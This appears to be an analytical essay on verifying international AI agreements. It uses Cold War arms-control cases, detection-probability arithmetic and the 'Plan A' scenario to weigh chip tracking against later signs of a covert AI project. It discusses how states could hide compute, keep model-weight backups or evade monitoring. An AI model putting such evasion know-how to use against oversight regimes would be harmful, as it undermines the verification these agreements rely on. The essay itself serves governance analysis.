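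The argument that dangerous uses need large data centres therefore looks weak for cyber operations, although it may still hold for research. The effects of an attack may also become weaker evidence of a secret model. IFP estimates that Chinese models and models with published weights are about eight months behind the leading American ones. If that gap persists, models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra will be widely available by around the middle of 2027, and a victim of such an attack will have little reason to suspect a secret one.

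## How much a second chance adds: odds of detection, time and reversal

A state that watches for secret weapons at deployment benefits only when it has already missed them in production. Let p1 be the chance that it detects a violation at the production stage. Let q be the chance that it detects the violation at deployment, given that it missed it earlier. Its overall chance of detection, P, is then:

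P = p1 + (1 − p1) × q

If p1 and q are both 0.5, P is 0.75, so the second chance adds 25 percentage points to the probability of detection. If q is only 0.1, because both chances depend on the same sign, P is 0.55 and the second chance adds just 5 points. These numbers are illustrative. Real ones can't be estimated from the historical record, because it leaves out every violation that nobody exposed.

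### Why both looks may fail

The value of q is easy to overestimate because the violators missed during production tend to be the better hidden ones. Suppose half of all violators work at conspicuous sites, where observers have a 90 percent chance of noticing them at each stage, and half work at well-hidden sites, where the chance is 10 percent. Observers then catch half of all violators during production, and nine in ten of those they miss are at hidden sites. Their chance of noticing a missed violator at deployment is therefore only 18 percent, which brings the total caught to 59 percent. Using the 50 percent average as q would overstate that total as 75 percent.

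The Soviet missiles in Cuba were a favourable case for detection, because they were hidden in ships' holds at sea but lost that cover at their launch sites.

A data centre that trains a model and then runs it is much less favourable for detection, because its owners can keep the same disguise. For quiet uses such as research or military planning, 0.1 seems a more reasonable guess for q than 0.5.

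### Nitze's standard

Detection also has to come early enough. It helps only if:

warning time > time to confirm + time to respond

Paul Nitze gave the best-known version of this test during the Senate hearings on the INF Treaty. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes his definition of effective verification. If the Soviet Union went beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States had to be able to detect this in time to respond effectively and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated the definition and added that the United States should also be able to detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

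Nitze's definition allows for small failures. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23s, a type of missile that the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy. Until then the United States had not known that East Germany, Czechoslovakia or Bulgaria had any. The Soviet Union said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect, and American officials accused it of negotiating in bad faith. But the 72 missiles the United States had missed made little difference to the military balance, because the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty.

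A small violation matters more when other countries have less. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, discussed a proposed ban on making uranium and plutonium for weapons. He thought that China, which then had perhaps 200 to 300 nuclear weapons, could secretly make material for 30 more without entirely upsetting the balance. But if every other country had given up its nuclear weapons, even a single weapon would matter almost immediately. An AI agreement that limited every declared model to low capability would create a similar problem, because even a modest secret model might then be the most capable in the world.

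*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for warning before a violator gains "any meaningful unauthorized advantage". This is stricter than Nitze's standard, which allows the violator some advantage as long as others can still take it away.

### The time test in Cuba and Siberia

In Cuba, the Americans needed 13 days to reach an agreement after finding the missiles, and Soviet crews used those days to prepare. On 20 October, American analysts concluded that crews at four sites might already be able to launch some missiles within about eight hours (State Department, *Supplement 1 to Joint Evaluation*, 1962). From photographs taken on 27 October, they judged that all 24 medium-range launchers were fully operational (later evaluation in State Department records, 1962). The CIA later put the completion of these sites in mid-November, so the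 analysts may have been too pessimistic, but Kennedy had to act on what they told him at the time.

By Nitze's standard, the Americans found the first medium-range missiles too late, the rest barely in time, and the sites for the larger missiles with time to spare. They still got the missiles removed, so a state that finds a deployment too late may be able to reverse it, but it has to do so while the other side can already fire.

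The Americans expected the Krasnoyarsk radar to be working four or five years after they found it. They took a year and a half to call it a definite violation and more than six years to get an unconditional Soviet promise to dismantle it, so diplomacy would have been too slow if the builders had kept to the expected schedule. But the United States could also have responded by improving its missiles, and it had years to do so before the radar could become part of a nationwide defence. Hafemeister describes the radar as a clear violation that was not militarily significant.

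Lack of time can reduce the value of a second chance as much as a low q can. Suppose p1 and q are both 0.5, and every detection in production comes early enough to act on, but only one in five detections at deployment does. The chance of a useful detection is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.55. It would be the same if q were 0.1 and there were always enough time to act.

### A model of hiding and finding

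The odds of detection can also change as technology improves. Allison and Herzog (2025) modelled this mathematically for secret nuclear weapons programmes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. Their model covers states that use AI to help make nuclear weapons, not states that hide AI models.

Allison and Herzog give the technology that helps states hide a programme a score of 20 today, and the technology that helps others find it a score of 50. If G is the hiders' score minus the finders' score, the chance of detecting an attempt is:

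0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × G))

With today's gap of −30, detection is almost certain. The chance of detection falls to 55 percent when the scores are equal and to about 12 percent when the hiders are 10 points ahead. It never drops below 10 percent, because Allison and Herzog assume there is always some chance of exposure.

They also assume that states attempt one secret programme every 20 years on average. They support this rate partly by counting programmes that outsiders have uncovered since 1991, which leaves out any that are still secret.

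In the model, the chance of at least one undetected programme within a decade is 16 percent if the hiders' technology initially doubles every three years, and 33 percent if it doubles every seven months. Three large, early improvements in detection almost eliminate the risk in the slow scenario but reduce it only to 32 percent in the fast one.

Allison and Herzog offer the model to organise the analysis, not as a prediction. Its results depend mostly on how many years of the decade the hiders are ahead, because the chance of detection drops steeply once they catch up. Allison and Herzog write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their formula gives a reduction of only about 6 percent. A slightly better chance of a lucky discovery therefore adds little once hiding has become easy. The model also treats detection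 as a single event, so it cannot show whether the discovery comes during production or deployment, or how much time is left.

### Plan A's estimates for a covert AI project

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown and delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes co-author Thomas Larsen, who wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

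The plan depends on making cheating slow. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. If, in the worst case, China has hidden the other 1.5 percent and is using them to train a dangerous military AI, the summary estimates that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that other countries could no longer resist.

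The authors are confident about finding chips because most are concentrated in huge data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Auditors in the few factories that make AI chips would check that new ones went only to licensed data centres, which both countries could inspect. Alexander expects the equipment for monitoring those data centres to take one or two years to develop.

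The estimate of more than a decade assumes that computing power drives much of the progress in AI, and a covert project would have little of it. In the version of the scenario that includes a covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development, or about 200 for each one the project has. But the project's share is only 0.25 percent of the world total. If it had the full 1.5 percent, the ratio would be about 33 to one, and the case for such slow progress would be weaker.

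The authors say they remain substantially uncertain about how much a state could hide, and members of their team had different intuitions about covert projects. They give an 80 percent range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could hide in a well-run effort begun a year before the agreement. This assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. Computing power counts as hidden if the United States has suspicions but no unambiguous evidence.

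They are more doubtful about the politics. They give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which covers an interview with Kokotajlo.

The 98.5 percent figure is a forecast of what two cooperating governments could achieve. Epoch AI has located only 15 percent without government help.

A decisive advantage is also a much higher threshold than Nitze's military significance, and a covert project could do serious harm long before reaching it. 500,000 H100-equivalents could run about 6,000 cyberattacks an hour if each used as much computing as the simulated break-ins that the British AI Security Institute tested.

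### Objections to the estimates

Plan A's estimate of more than a decade would be far too long if a covert project could make rapid progress with few chips. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers might discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Another reader replied that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing, but gave no source.

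The plan partly reflects this concern. Under it, AI would improve mainly through additional chips, because a covert project can use published ideas but cannot copy hardware. Regulators would also slow the development of better algorithms. Alexander concedes that an agreement between countries that do not trust each other would become impossible once someone could train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware universities own.

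Another critic guessed that regulating algorithms could not slow progress by more than a factor of two. The critic imagined an Indian company whose new training data makes its model subtly more capable, although its scores on standard tests barely change. An American agency with 200 employees hears about this from academics and starts talking to the Indian regulators, but competitors have probably copied the method before those talks produce a result. The example points to a real difficulty with the time test, since officials may need far longer to confirm a violation when it is an idea than when it is a building full of chips.

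The same critic also noted, in the paper's favour, that AI chips probably wear out after about five years of use, so a project that could not replace them would lose most of its computing power long before the decade ended.

Even if the authors are right that a covert project would take about a decade, the margin is narrow. Their agreement would begin in the late 2020s and need until about 2040 to achieve its purpose, which would use up most or all of that time. They also worry much more about covert projects if the agreement starts after AI has begun to speed up AI research.

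### Results within days

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, found it in 88 hours. That adds up to about 100 years of work. A state that put a secret model to use might therefore have important results in less than four days. Other governments would have very little time to react if they noticed the model only when this work began. By comparison, Kennedy's advisers were still debating what to do 88 hours after interpreters found the missiles in Cuba.

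This is consistent with the estimate of more than a decade, because a mathematical result is not itself a strategic advantage. While a state turns a discovery into a military advantage, its opponents may find a way to counter it. The 88 hours exclude the time it took to train the model and develop the mathematics it drew on. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The problem also suited AI unusually well, because it had a precise statement and a computer could check the proof.

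How soon a result matters depends on what it is. A state could use a newly discovered way into an enemy's network the same day. A better missile design would still require a factory, flight tests and launchers, any of which might reveal the project. One of Plan A's critics similarly argued that unless a superintelligence could somehow build invincible weapons in a basement, its owners would have to manufacture robots, computers and drones on a scale that other countries would notice.

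### What other governments could undo

If other governments discover a covert project, they can try to take away what it has built. The chips are the easier part to take away, because inspectors can count, remove or destroy physical objects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would respond to violations with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could then turn to other ways of disrupting the work.

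The weights are much harder to recover. A government could delete its model in front of inspectors, but they would not know whether it had kept another copy. In Cuba, the Americans could at least compare the missiles leaving the island with a Soviet total, but inspectors would have no such total for copies of a model.

A copy of the model is useless without chips to run it, so seizing the hardware would still stop the project for a time. But the owners could start again with far fewer chips than they had used for training. Seizing chips also would not undo what the model had already done, such as stealing files, and the owners could keep a weapon design on paper, as Iraq kept its documents.

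It is safer to prevent copying in the first place. In Plan A, the monitored data centres have outside connections so slow that sending out an advanced model's weights would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. These precautions might work at declared sites, but the owners of a hidden site would have no reason to adopt them and good reason to keep backups. Other governments therefore gain a lot by finding a covert project before it finishes training, when its owners have at most a partly trained model to hide.

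### Would fear of exposure stop a violator?

Detection may be most useful when it deters a violation. In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring*, the deputy director of central intelligence argued that being able to detect and respond to violations discourages the other side from committing them.

Suppose a violator gains B if nobody detects the violation and loses C if somebody does, and the probability of detection is P. The violator should expect to lose by cheating if P × C is greater than (1 − P) × B. When P is 0.5, the loss has to be larger than the gain to deter cheating. If a second chance at detection raises P to 0.75, a loss of just over a third of the gain is enough. If it raises P only to 0.55, the loss still has to be more than about four fifths of the gain.

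A government that has already trained a secret model without being noticed now has to worry only about q, the chance of being caught using it. If q is 0.5, fear of exposure should keep the government from using the model as long as the loss from being caught would exceed the gain from undetected use. If q is 0.1, the loss would have to be more than nine times the gain.

Persuading such a government to leave its model unused would be a success, because an unused model does little harm. But the government could pick the uses that others were least likely to detect, or save the model for a war, when it might no longer care whether anyone found out.

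Readers of Plan A disagreed about how well deterrence would work. One put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at more than 70 percent and thought that other countries would very likely bomb it. This reader concluded that neither the United States nor China would start one, especially if both were afraid of AI. Another replied that each country would still gain from a model slightly more powerful than the agreement allowed, however low the limit. The first reader answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would gain by cheating.

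The 70 percent figure is a personal guess. The threat of bombing is also not very believable against a country with nuclear weapons. Sanctions or the end of the agreement are more likely penalties, but a government that expected a decisive advantage might accept them.

The historical cases also give little reason to think that the risk of detection deters cheating. Khrushchev sent missiles to an island that American aircraft regularly photographed. Soviet planners put the Krasnoyarsk radar where satellites could see it. Iraq prepared to take uranium out of fuel that inspectors would probably check within months. But these are all cases in which deterrence failed, because a government that decides not to cheat leaves no violation to find.

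Allison and Herzog's model gives some idea of what could happen if deterrence weakened. They assume that up to four times as many states would attempt a secret programme if hiders gained a large lead. In the fast scenario, this raises the chance of at least one undetected programme within a decade from 33 to 76 percent. They say they chose these settings because they were plausible, not because of any historical precedent.

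### Tracking chips or waiting for later signs

Governments designing an AI agreement have to decide where to look hardest. If the chance of detecting a violation in production (p1) is 0.5, and the chance of detecting it at deployment after missing it in production (q) is 0.1, raising p1 by 0.1 adds nine percentage points to the total chance of detection, while raising q by 0.1 adds five. Detection in production also leaves more time to respond, and may come before there are any finished weights to copy.

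This is a strong argument for treating chips as the long-lead item, much as the ABM Treaty's negotiators treated large radars. Under the draft agreement from Scher and colleagues, governments would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. The agreement would ban training runs above about 10^24 calculations and require approval for those above 10^22. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed reliable monitoring devices for them.

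Chips would give less warning than the radars did. The Soviet Union had to build each new radar, but millions of AI chips already exist. A government that hid some before an agreement began would already have finished the slowest part of the work. Tracking chips would also become less useful as better algorithms reduced the number a project needed, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research too.

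Wasil and colleagues list automatic tracking of chip locations as one of ten possible verification methods, but warn that those that rely on special hardware may need further development. Governments could also search customs records for chip shipments, which requires no special hardware. A violator might evade this by making its own chips or using older ones.

Relying on later signs, such as unusual cyber attacks or tips from informants, would be cheaper and less intrusive than inspecting data centres. But governments might have only hours of warning before an attack on a computer network.

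Even governments that tracked chips would need these later signs to find whatever their search had missed. Plan A allows for missing 1.5 percent of the world's chips, which is about 300,000 by Epoch AI's count, enough for almost 19,000 groups of 16.
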